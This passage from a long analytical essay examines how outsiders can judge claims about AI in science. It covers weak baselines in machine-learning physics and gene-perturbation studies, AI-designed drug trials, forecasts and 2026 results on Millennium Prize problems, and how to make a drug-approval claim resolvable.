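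The blogger admits to seeing the press coverage but not opening the paper, because the reported 44% gain seemed unsurprising. That is probably the most useful detail in the story, because people check claims that shock them and are less likely to check those that don't.

### Beating an easy opponent

Faked data are rare. Comparisons that make the AI look better than it is are much more common. The most thorough evidence comes from physics simulation, where *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers. It also explains how such comparisons go wrong and re-runs some of them.

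Comparing two methods at unequal accuracy can inflate a claimed speedup. Suppose a standard program solves a problem in 100 seconds with an error of 0.1%. An AI solves it in half a second with an error of 3%, and its developers announce that it is 200 times faster. But the standard program can also run on a coarser grid, where it takes one second and has an error of 3%, so the AI is only twice as fast at equal accuracy.

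McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the published comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven of them. One claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, and another became a tenfold slowdown. The AI kept some advantage in the other three cases, so a tool tested against a weak baseline may still be useful, but its headline number can't be trusted.

They also checked whether failures go unreported. Of 232 abstracts that reported results, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones. They then compared the 76 papers claiming that AI beat standard methods with 60 papers on a type of AI solver that specialists know to be slower than those methods. Of the 76, 80% gave the speed comparison in the abstract, while only 12% of the 60 gave it anywhere in the paper. Someone who counts successes in the published literature will therefore not see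 most of the failures.

McGreivy reports that Stephan Hoyer, who led a Google team working on the same problem, independently reached similar conclusions and moved on to weather forecasting. Hoyer had co-written a paper with one of the results that McGreivy and Hakim re-ran. That gave him more reason than most to defend the field, so his agreement is stronger evidence than an outside sceptic's.

In a similar case from biology, several teams trained large models on data from millions of cells and reported that the models could predict how a cell will respond when researchers turn a gene up or down. A good prediction could save an experiment. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such models against very simple methods.

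One of their tests used data on 100 genes that experimenters had turned up one at a time and 124 pairs that they had turned up together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The simple method added the two single effects. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and gene B lowers it by 0.5, the predicted rise for the pair is 1.5. All the models had substantially larger errors than this method. For genes that were not altered in the training data, no model consistently beat predicting the average effect for every change.

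To make the comparison fair, the researchers asked the models' developers to review their code. One team sent in a fix, but it made that team's model perform worse, so the researchers kept the original code. They also explained why the models had looked better in earlier comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS, one of the seven models, with a model that was not built to handle unseen genes and with a rule that predicts no change.

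Researchers still disagree about whether deep-learning models beat simple methods at this task. Wong, Hill and Moccia, a team at Pfizer, also beat the leading models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025). But *VCBench* (2026) notes that deep-learning models can show an advantage on measures that focus on what is specific to each gene, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question unsettled. Biologists have responded with the Virtual Cell Challenge, an open contest that borrows the idea behind CASP. Entrants predict how cells of a given type will respond without having seen any altered cells of that type, and the organisers keep the answers hidden.

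### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drug trials are a good check on AI, because a regulator sets the standard and the results depend on how patients do. The best-known figures come from Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group, who in 2024 counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished each phase. In Phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a few dozen people, 21 of 24 (88%) succeeded, compared with about 52% across the industry from 2011 to 2020. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in patients, 4 of 10 (40%) succeeded, compared with about 29%.

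About 58% of drugs then pass Phase 3, which uses many more patients, and regulators approve about 91% of those that do. Multiplying the four industry rates gives a drug entering trials an 8% chance of approval. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 87.5% (21 of 24) and changed nothing else, the chance would be 13%. McGreivy, though sceptical, mentions the Phase 1 figures as one of the few encouraging signs.

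But the numbers are small. With 4 successes in 10, the true Phase 2 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The Phase 1 result is more reliable, since even the low end of its range (68%) beats the industry average. It suggests that AI helps chemists make molecules that are safe and behave well in the body. However, a drug that does nothing can pass Phase 1, and choosing the right protein to act on depends on predictive validity, which better chemistry can't improve.

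The failures look much like other drug failures. Exscientia, a British company, announced in 2020 that it had designed the first AI-made molecule to enter human trials, in under a year instead of the usual four or five. Its partner dropped the drug after Phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment was safe but did not relieve patients' symptoms in a Phase 2 trial in 2023. Recursion, whose robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, dropped its most advanced drug in 2025 when longer-term results did not confirm earlier hints of a benefit.

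The drug rentosertib is the most important success so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose its target, a protein involved in lung scarring, and to design the molecule. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result still needs to be confirmed in the Phase 3 trial, where the first patient received the drug in September 2026.

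Insilico started the project around 2019 and took about 18 months to get from target to candidate drug. Approval is very unlikely before 2030, about 11 years after the start. If the first stage would normally have taken four years, AI saved two and a half years and cut the project from 13.5 years to 11, making it about 1.2 times as fast. Scientific American reports a similar figure from Roche, which credits AI with developing one cancer drug candidate 25% faster than usual.

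### Which drugs count as AI-discovered?

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion up front, may be on sale much sooner. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported in June that zasocitinib had beaten its main rival. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14% on the rival drug, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The US regulator, the FDA, should decide by mid-March 2027 whether to approve it.

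Lists of AI drugs often put zasocitinib at the top, yet pharmaphorum's report does not mention AI at all. Nimbus found the molecule with software from the company Schrödinger that calculates from physics how tightly a molecule binds. Machine learning seems to have played a smaller part. The target was no discovery either, since the rival drug acts on the same protein. The definition therefore decides when the FDA approves, or approved, an AI-discovered drug:

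| What "AI-discovered" means | Example | FDA approval |
|---|---|---|
| Software helped to design the molecule | HIV drugs such as saquinavir | 1995 |
| AI proposed a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for COVID | 2022 |
| Large-scale physics simulation, with some machine learning | Zasocitinib | Decision due March 2027 |
| AI chose the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib | About 2030, if the trial succeeds |

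A company head who says AI drugs have arrived and a critic who says there are none may agree about every drug in the table but define "AI drug" differently. LEAP's organisers had to choose a definition for this reason.

### Signs an outsider could have used

Prestige and the size of a claim are poor guides to whether it will hold up. *Nature* published both the A-Lab paper and the GNoME paper, and a Nobel laureate praised Toner-Rodgers. The largest speed-ups in physics simulation rested on weak baselines, but a reader who distrusted all huge gains would have rejected AlphaFold in 2020 and accepted Toner-Rodgers's 44%.

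It works better to ask who decided what counted as success.

| Claim | Who decided what counted as success | Time to a serious outside check | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, 2020 | CASP's organisers | None, since the test came first | Nearly everything |
| GNoME, 2023 | DeepMind | Four months | The method, but not the count |
| A-Lab, 2023 | The A-Lab's own software and team | Weeks for the critique, 26 months for the correction | The automation, but not the novelty |
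| Gene-change models, 2023–24 | The models' developers | About a year | Still in dispute |
| Toner-Rodgers, 2024 | The author | Six months | Nothing |

Weather forecasting also fits the pattern. McGreivy counts it among AI's real successes, with forecasts up to 20% more accurate than traditional ones, and each day's weather is a new blind test of the forecasts.

Even so, a hidden test can mislead if its score measures the wrong thing. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) explains that common scores for gene-change models can reward a model for predicting the response that all altered cells share, when biologists want to know how the effect of changing each gene differs. A model could win such a contest and still be useless for choosing experiments. CASP avoided this problem because it scored how far predicted atoms were from their real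 positions, which is nearly what biologists care about.

Open data make mistakes easier to find, but they don't separate good claims from bad ones. DeepMind published its crystals and the A-Lab its X-ray patterns, and critics used them to find errors. AlphaFold's claim held up, though its code stayed private until July 2021, eight months after its success. A lack of openness matters most when nobody independent has run a test, and Toner-Rodgers is the clearest case. He described a randomised trial with a large sample and a proper comparison group, so a reader who checked only the design would have rated the study highly. Nobody outside could see the data or even learn the company's name.

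Before any announcement, a non-expert can also ask whether a field has data as good as the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on data from earlier gene-change experiments helped to predict the effects of gene changes, but training on millions of ordinary cells barely helped. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI for materials also needs chemists' knowledge, because data are scarce and synthesis is complex. But GNoME had a good collection of known crystals to learn from and still overcounted, so good data are at best a reason to take a claim seriously.

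Drug trials are the hardest case to classify. They have an independent judge, a fixed standard and usually a placebo, so a drug that passes Phase 3 almost certainly works. But a trial doesn't compare companies that use AI with companies that don't, so rentosertib could succeed without showing that AI made anything faster. To find that out, someone would have to define what counts as using AI, then follow all the projects that began in a given year, with and without AI, and record how long each took, what it cost and whether it failed.

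## Do experts and forecasters underrate AI?

A non-expert who knows about the A-Lab, the MIT paper and forty years of promises in drug research will probably give the next announcement less credit. That is usually sensible, but people who discount every claim can end up underrating AI. The clearest evidence of this comes from mathematics.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September that year the LEAP expert panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, another. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed most about 2040, with a quarter giving a chance of 30% or less and another quarter giving 81% or more. Computer scientists, economists,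 superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers.

### The arguments in 2025

The optimists' most concrete evidence was a hint from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and might need a year or a year and a half. Journalists later identified it as the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can predict something physically impossible, such as an infinite speed. Most people with low forecasts didn't mention the hint or dismissed it as company talk. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said of the problems in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious."

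Optimists also cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and computers' ability to check proofs. Pessimists replied that gifted teenagers can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. One specialist thought AI could get new results with known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

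Many pessimists started from the base rate of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − exp(−t/25). Counting from the end of the survey, this gives:

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| Median LEAP expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Dan Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

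The median expert's first two numbers almost exactly match what the base rate gives. This may be a coincidence, since panelists offered many other reasons for their forecasts, but in effect the median expert expected the next five years to look like the previous 25.

Mayland is a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP report. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that his forecast depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis. He also considered which way he was more likely to be wrong, and decided that he was probably underestimating progress because the AI that DeepMind was already using would not get worse.

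### What happened in 2026

In February a group of mathematicians ran a test called First Proof. They took ten small theorems from their own unpublished papers and gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove them. OpenAI's model proved about five and Google's about six, and together they proved as many as eight, as Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said this was better than he had expected. In May, according to The Washington Post (2026), OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős proposed in 1946.

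OpenAI announced on 8 September that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem by finding a case where the equations blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that the agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. On 6 October OpenAI released many more results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 of them, almost all from a simple prompt, while the mathematician Olle Häggström counts 722 manuscripts.

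On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, in about six weeks. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is roughly that prime numbers are spread no more unevenly than if they had been placed at random. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog.

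Hassabis was therefore nearly right about the timing, although it was a rival company that solved the Navier-Stokes problem, 20 months after his hint. Two weeks before that solution, Brown University (2026) reported that Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who worked with DeepMind, had found blow-ups only in related equations. Hassabis's target for AI-designed drugs, set in the same month as his hint, was delayed by a year.

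### Has LEAP's question been answered?

Under Murphy and colleagues' rule, the answer is yes if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. The help is substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians from the field agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Without such a report, the answer is no.

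Nothing had clearly met this rule by early December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but does not declare either problem solved. The institute is waiting for people to understand the proofs, and defends the "unhurried" pace of its evaluation.

The answer for 2027 depends on how strictly LEAP's organisers interpret their rule. Mayland assumed that a problem counts as solved only when it meets the prize's conditions of publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. On that reading, no proof from 2026 can count by the end of 2027, so he forecast 2%. A proof would have to be in print by the end of 2028 to count by 2030, and Alpöge has not yet released a readable version. His attempts to get one from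 Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. The rule itself includes none of these conditions, so a plain statement from the institute could settle the question sooner.

The median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.01 if the answer is no and 0.81 if it is yes. The first score is nearly perfect, but anyone who read the forecast as a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem would have been badly misled.

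The 2040 forecast is a better guide to what the experts thought of AI, because a two-year wait matters little over 15 years. Spread evenly, 60% by 2040 is about 6% a year, and an expert who expected AI to keep improving would have put the first year lower. Navier-Stokes was solved a week short of a year after the survey closed. An event with a 6% chance happens about one time in 17, so this alone can't show that experts underrate AI. The case is stronger because a second problem was solved ten weeks later, and because experts and superforecasters had made similar errors about AI test scores in the 2022 tournament.

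The five mathematicians might also disagree about who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on Navier-Stokes with Alpöge, says the key ideas came from two human mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. OpenAI's proof relies on an outside force pushing the fluid, and Scientific American expected some mathematicians to call this a loophole. Buckmaster and Alpöge have since announced a proof that does not use this force.

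### Forecasts just before the Riemann proof

In November 2025, the median forecast on a Metaculus question with 21 forecasters was that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059, according to the page for isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). The forecast on a separate question was in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that many forecasters never update their forecasts. He thinks they really expected a solution somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

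Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also collects forecasts of when AI will solve a Millennium problem alone and have the proof published in a journal. The median was December 2035 with 17 forecasters and June 2035 with 20, so a few people can shift it by half a year. Anyone who quotes such a number should check how many people made forecasts and how many have updated them recently.

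Outdated forecasts can't explain all of the surprise. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 about a month before Alpöge's announcement. Claude did no better when asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

Traders then swung the other way, and within a week the Kalshi price of a contract on someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 cents to more than 50. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A move from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, so traders acted as if the Riemann proof was 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is resolved before 2028 as in one where it isn't. Mowshowitz thought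 the old price had been too low and the new one was an overreaction. He also thought 16% was too high for a verified answer within 37 days, and the prices for 2029 to 2035 were too low given the price for 2028.

### Two false alarms

Sceptics had good reason to be wary of AI companies' claims about mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that people had already published.

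In August 2026 Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, and headlines suggested that it had solved the hypothesis itself. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Even 100% would not have been enough, because a vanishingly small share of the zeros could still lie elsewhere. James Maynard of Oxford praised the work but saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

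Maynard was talking about the approaches he could see in August. Alpöge's account of the eventual proof begins with a different idea, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. A reader who took the correction to mean that the hypothesis would stay unproved for decades would have been wrong within three months. A specialist can often tell that a particular method won't work, but it is much harder to know that nobody will find one that does.

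In mathematics, an outsider can do better than discount every claim equally. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed retracting, while several without one had. Anyone can ask whether a certificate exists. They should also ask who wrote the statement that the computer checked, since a correct proof of the wrong statement doesn't support the claim. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Lean's public library, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement.

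### Forecasts beyond mathematics

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, helped score the answers. The forecasters were probably more likely than most people to overrate AI, since they came mostly through the site's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better than people by 2030.

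| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
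| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters got two of the five test scores almost exactly right, overrated AI on one and underrated it on two. They also predicted only a little over half the actual revenue, so AI's effects in the real world don't always come later than its enthusiasts expect. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could be chance. Following the field closely seems to have helped more than having the right view of its long-run future, at least over one year.

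Experts in other fields have made larger errors. Biosecurity experts in a 2025 study expected AI to pass a test threshold around 2030, but it had already passed it by early 2025.

### Why were the forecasts too low?

Four explanations are common, and the evidence doesn't support them equally.

Fast, certain checking is probably the most important reason that AI moved so fast in mathematics. Suppose one attempt in a thousand at a proof succeeds. If a specialist needs a week to check each attempt, finding the good one takes about 20 years on average. A computer can reject the failures quickly. One independent program checked the entire Riemann proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People did the checking in First Proof, and Litt said that the models there also produced thousands of pages of "garbage",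 with mistakes that were easy to miss.

But LEAP's optimists had already pointed out in 2025 that computers can check proofs, and the median expert still said 10%. Easy checking also doesn't guarantee that AI will succeed. Elliptic curves of high rank are equations with unusually many independent solutions, and checking a proposed one is much easier than finding one. Yet the day before the Riemann announcement, Quanta Magazine described the search for them as an example of AI's current limits.

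Progress in mathematics can be sudden partly because the work doesn't have to wait for physical processes. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, as many as one person working full-time for 440 years, though an agent may get more or less done in an hour than a mathematician would. A two-year animal study can't be finished in 88 hours, however much money is spent on it.

Old base rates misled people more than they should have, since a problem can stay unsolved partly because few people try to solve it. Scientific American reported that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis because they thought it a waste of time. A century without a proof is weaker evidence of difficulty if few people were working on one. Once attempts took little effort, the old success rate was a poor guide to the new one. In drug research, companies had tried hard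 and spent heavily for decades, so their record of failure is stronger evidence of difficulty.

The last explanation is that the experts knew the problems but not the AI. This fits the Clay Institute's president and some of the mathematicians, and in the 2022 tournament, AI specialists predicted AI test scores better than superforecasters did. But LEAP's computer scientists gave roughly the same forecasts as everyone else. Whether forecasters have seen the AI companies' unreleased systems may matter more than whether they are mathematicians or AI researchers, because an AI expert who tests only public models is relying on out-of-date evidence. The best public models could prove only two of First Proof's ten theorems, while the companies' own systems solved about eight. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes agents also ran on an unreleased model.

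Some people suggested another explanation, that the Riemann hypothesis had been easier than everyone thought. Nate Soares, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that finding much more efficient ways to build AI might be "easier than expected" too. People had also singled out the hypothesis before AI solved it. In 2024, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it.

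### Which sciences are like mathematics?

The features that made forecasts for mathematics too low exist elsewhere, but few fields have all of them.

| Field | Can a computer check a result? | Does the work wait for the physical world? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Yes, with near certainty, once the proof is in Lean | No |
| Software and hacking | Often, by running the program or the attack | Rarely |
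| Physics simulation | Partly, against a slower standard program | Sometimes |
| Predicting new crystals | Roughly, by calculations that can mislead | Yes, someone has to make them |
| Protein shapes | Only against laboratory measurements | Yes, though thousands of measured shapes already existed |
| New drugs | No | Yes, for years of trials |

An easy but unreliable check can be worse than a laborious one. GNoME's calculations, for example, repeated one mistake across a huge database. Forecasters should look for fields where checking is both easy and reliable before they abandon the old base rate. Even in those fields, they can overrate AI as well as underrate it. The AI Digest's forecasters, for example, overrated AI's ability to fix software.

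Human understanding may be a bottleneck in mathematics that Lean can't remove. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026), mathematicians said the Navier-Stokes solution wasn't teaching them much. Aaronson expects that people will probably take years to understand and rebuild the Riemann proof. Mathematics became far faster in 2026 if its product is proved theorems, but if its product is human understanding, AI sped up one stage and left a large backlog at the next. Litt made a similar point about everyday research in an interview with Epoch AI, asking whether finding a lemma faster really speeds anyone up if having a good idea takes as long as before.

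Most sciences include some work that a computer can check and some that it can't. A drug company writes software, calculates how molecules bind and runs trials, so its experts could badly underrate AI at writing software and still be right that new drugs won't arrive much sooner.

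## Which method suits which claim?

Defenders of each method tend to recommend it for everything. Hanson, for example, expects a market to forecast at least as well as any other public method. Governments also have a good administrative reason to settle on one method. An official who can choose a method for each claim can pick the one that will probably give the minister's preferred answer. Using one method for every claim for ten years would also build a record that outsiders could score.

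No single method suits both a proof that a computer will check next week and a forecast of drug approvals in 2035.

| | Horizon it suits | Cost | Need for resolution criteria | Exposure to interested parties | What a decision-maker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured elicitation | Any, with little proof of accuracy beyond a few years | Weeks of work by experts and a trained analyst | Helpful for collecting answers, essential for scoring them | High if the experts' funding depends on the claim | A range, with reasons, and a view of where experts disagree |
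| Track records | Months to about two years | Low (a few dollars for an AI forecast) | Essential, for old predictions as well as the new one | Low in tournaments, high if claimants choose which predictions to show | Grounds for trusting one forecaster's number over another's |
| Adversarial collaboration | As long as the test takes, often years | High | Essential, and both camps must accept them | Open, since each camp polices the other | Evidence about which camp understands one step of the research |
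| Prediction market | Months to about two years | Up to about $7,000 a question in subsidy, plus a judge | Essential, because traders exploit loose wording | Insiders can profit, and a rich company can move a thin market for a while | One probability that changes daily |

To stop officials from picking whichever method gives the answer they want, a ministry could write down in advance how it will choose one. If a test can settle the claim within a year for a small fraction of the money at stake, the ministry pays for the test. If the answer will arrive within about two years anyway, it asks forecasters with good records or opens a prediction market. For anything later, it starts from the base rate and asks experts about the parts of the claim instead of the whole. How to reward accuracy over a decade is still unsolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists ways to encourage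 truthful long-run forecasts among the methods the institute is developing.

### Making a claim about new drugs checkable

Suppose a company head tells a legislator that "AI will double the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year by 2035". The claim includes a number and a date, but nobody could settle it as worded.

The first problem is deciding what to count. According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), the agency's drug centre approved 46 "novel" drugs in 2025, meaning drugs new to the United States. Including approvals from the centre that handles vaccines and gene therapies brings the total to 58. If new doses and formulations of older drugs also count, the drug centre alone approved 123 products.

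The yearly count also jumps around. It went from 22 in 2016 to 46 in 2017, so it doubled in a single year, and nobody credits AI. A three-year average is safer. The average for 2016 to 2025 was about 47, so doubling means 94 a year. The rewritten question might be:

> Will the FDA's drug centre approve at least 282 novel drugs in 2033, 2034 and 2035 combined? The count will come from the FDA's published list as of 30 June 2036. Emergency authorisations, new uses and new formulations do not count. If the FDA has changed its definition of a novel drug, the 2025 definition applies.

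The FDA's *Compilation of CDER New Molecular Entity (NME) Drug and New Biologic Approvals* already lists every such drug since 1985. The exclusions are adapted from Mantic's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, which addresses a different question.

The rewritten question leaves out the words "AI will" because FDA records do not show whether a company used AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), so no official source could settle that part. Approvals also change for other reasons. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency is still short of staff after large numbers of employees left in 2025. A new FDA voucher scheme aims to cut some reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. If every review became ten months shorter, ten months' worth of approvals would arrive early, but only once, and the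 yearly count would then return to its old level. The chance that approvals double for any reason is therefore an upper limit on the chance that AI doubles them.

A legislator who cares about health might prefer a measure such as deaths, since half of the 2025 approvals were for rare diseases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term, because these deaths occur mainly where health systems are poor.

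### The base rate

Yearly approvals have roughly doubled once in about seven decades, so the base rate for a doubling is 14% per decade. The recent rise was smaller than a doubling. The FDA's average of 38 approvals a year since 2007 implies about 29 a year from 2007 to 2015, compared with 47 in the decade after. Another rise of the same proportion would bring the average to about 76.

Drug launches over the next few years can also be partly predicted, because the drugs are already in trials. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from a company that runs trials and sells health data, forecasts that companies will launch 350 to 400 new substances worldwide over the next five years, compared with 388 in the past five. If that is right, nearly all of the doubling would have to happen after 2030, and 5% seems a fairer starting point than 14%.

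Drug approvals in 2026 give an enthusiast little support, because the FDA is on pace for a good year but not an unusual one. Its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 by 11 September, a pace of about 57 a year, and Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, calls the third quarter the year's busiest so far. The FDA approved 59 in 2018.

### What a better first phase is worth

Claims like this one often rely on the high Phase 1 success rate of AI-designed drugs. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the probability of passing each stage for all drugs from 2014 to 2023. Multiplying these four probabilities gives the chance of approval. The other rows change one stage at a time.

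| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | FDA review | Approvals per 100 entering trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 47% | 28% | 55% | 92% | 6.7 |
| Phase 1 at 75% | 75% | 28% | 55% | 92% | 10.6 |
| Phase 1 at 88% | 88% | 28% | 55% | 92% | 12.5 |
| Every drug passes Phase 1 | 100% | 28% | 55% | 92% | 14.2 |
| Phase 2 twice as good | 47% | 56% | 55% | 92% | 13.3 |

The 88% is the early count of 21 successes in 24 molecules. The 75% comes from Roland's *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026) and covers small companies' AI programmes over the latest three years. Researchers define success slightly differently across datasets, so the rows are approximate. The industry average also counts a drug once for each disease it is tried in (10,954 combinations of drug and disease in total, according to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success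 Rates Falling?*), so a drug's chance of approval for at least one disease is higher than 6.7%.

Even with an 88% pass rate at one stage of testing, about seven in eight of these drugs would still fail. Going from 6.7 to 12.5 approvals per hundred would nearly double the total if the better rate applied to every drug, but it doesn't. If it applied to a third of programmes, the average would be 8.6, a rise of 29%.

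The extra drugs that pass Phase 1 may also be weaker. Norstella attributes part of a long fall in Phase 1 success to companies that drop drugs early when a blood test or scan shows no effect. A high pass rate can therefore mean a company is postponing its failures. If the additional 41 drugs per hundred passed Phase 2 at half the usual rate, the total would be 9.6 instead of 12.5. Roland's data are somewhat reassuring, since the AI programmes did as well in Phase 2 as similar companies' other programmes, but the group was small.

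Time is the biggest obstacle to doubling drug approvals. Drug trials take about a decade, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn't That Far Away* (2026), so most of the drugs that the FDA will approve in 2033 to 2035 are in trials now or will enter them soon. IntuitionLabs cites a conference analysis that found 117 AI-enabled treatments that had ever entered human trials. If each has a 12.5% chance of approval, they would produce about 15 approvals in total, but doubling requires 47 extra approvals every year. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports survey data suggesting that the number of development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years, which would help but fall far short of what doubling requires.

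The claim could still come true if AI made trials much shorter. If the time from first trial to approval fell by one year every year, each calendar year would deliver two years' worth of drugs, and annual approvals would stay at twice their usual number while the time kept falling. But the IQVIA Institute found that trials took longer in 2025 and that the gaps between them grew by three months.

### What each method would add

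Someone using structured elicitation should ask people who run trials for the inputs, such as how long trials will take in 2030 and how many drugs will enter them, and then widen the ranges those people give. A panel of AI specialists would be less useful for this. LEAP's forecasters disagreed even on whether politics would speed up or slow down approvals. Some expected deregulation to speed them up, and others expected disruption at the FDA to slow them down.

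Forecasters with good records would probably start from the base rate without prompting, so they are a useful check on the specialists. But nobody has a record of forecasting drug approvals ten years ahead, and few people are building one. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an investigational new drug (IND) application*, the crowd gave a 9% chance that by the end of 2035 the FDA would accept an application based only on computer simulations to begin human trials. The question has ended, and the site will not score it.

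An adversarial collaboration could look for the main source of disagreement, which here is probably how long trials take. The two camps might randomly assign hospitals to recruit patients with or without an AI system and see which group fills its places first. If the hospitals using AI finished first, a doubling would become only slightly more likely, because recruitment is one part of a trial and trials are one part of the path to approval.

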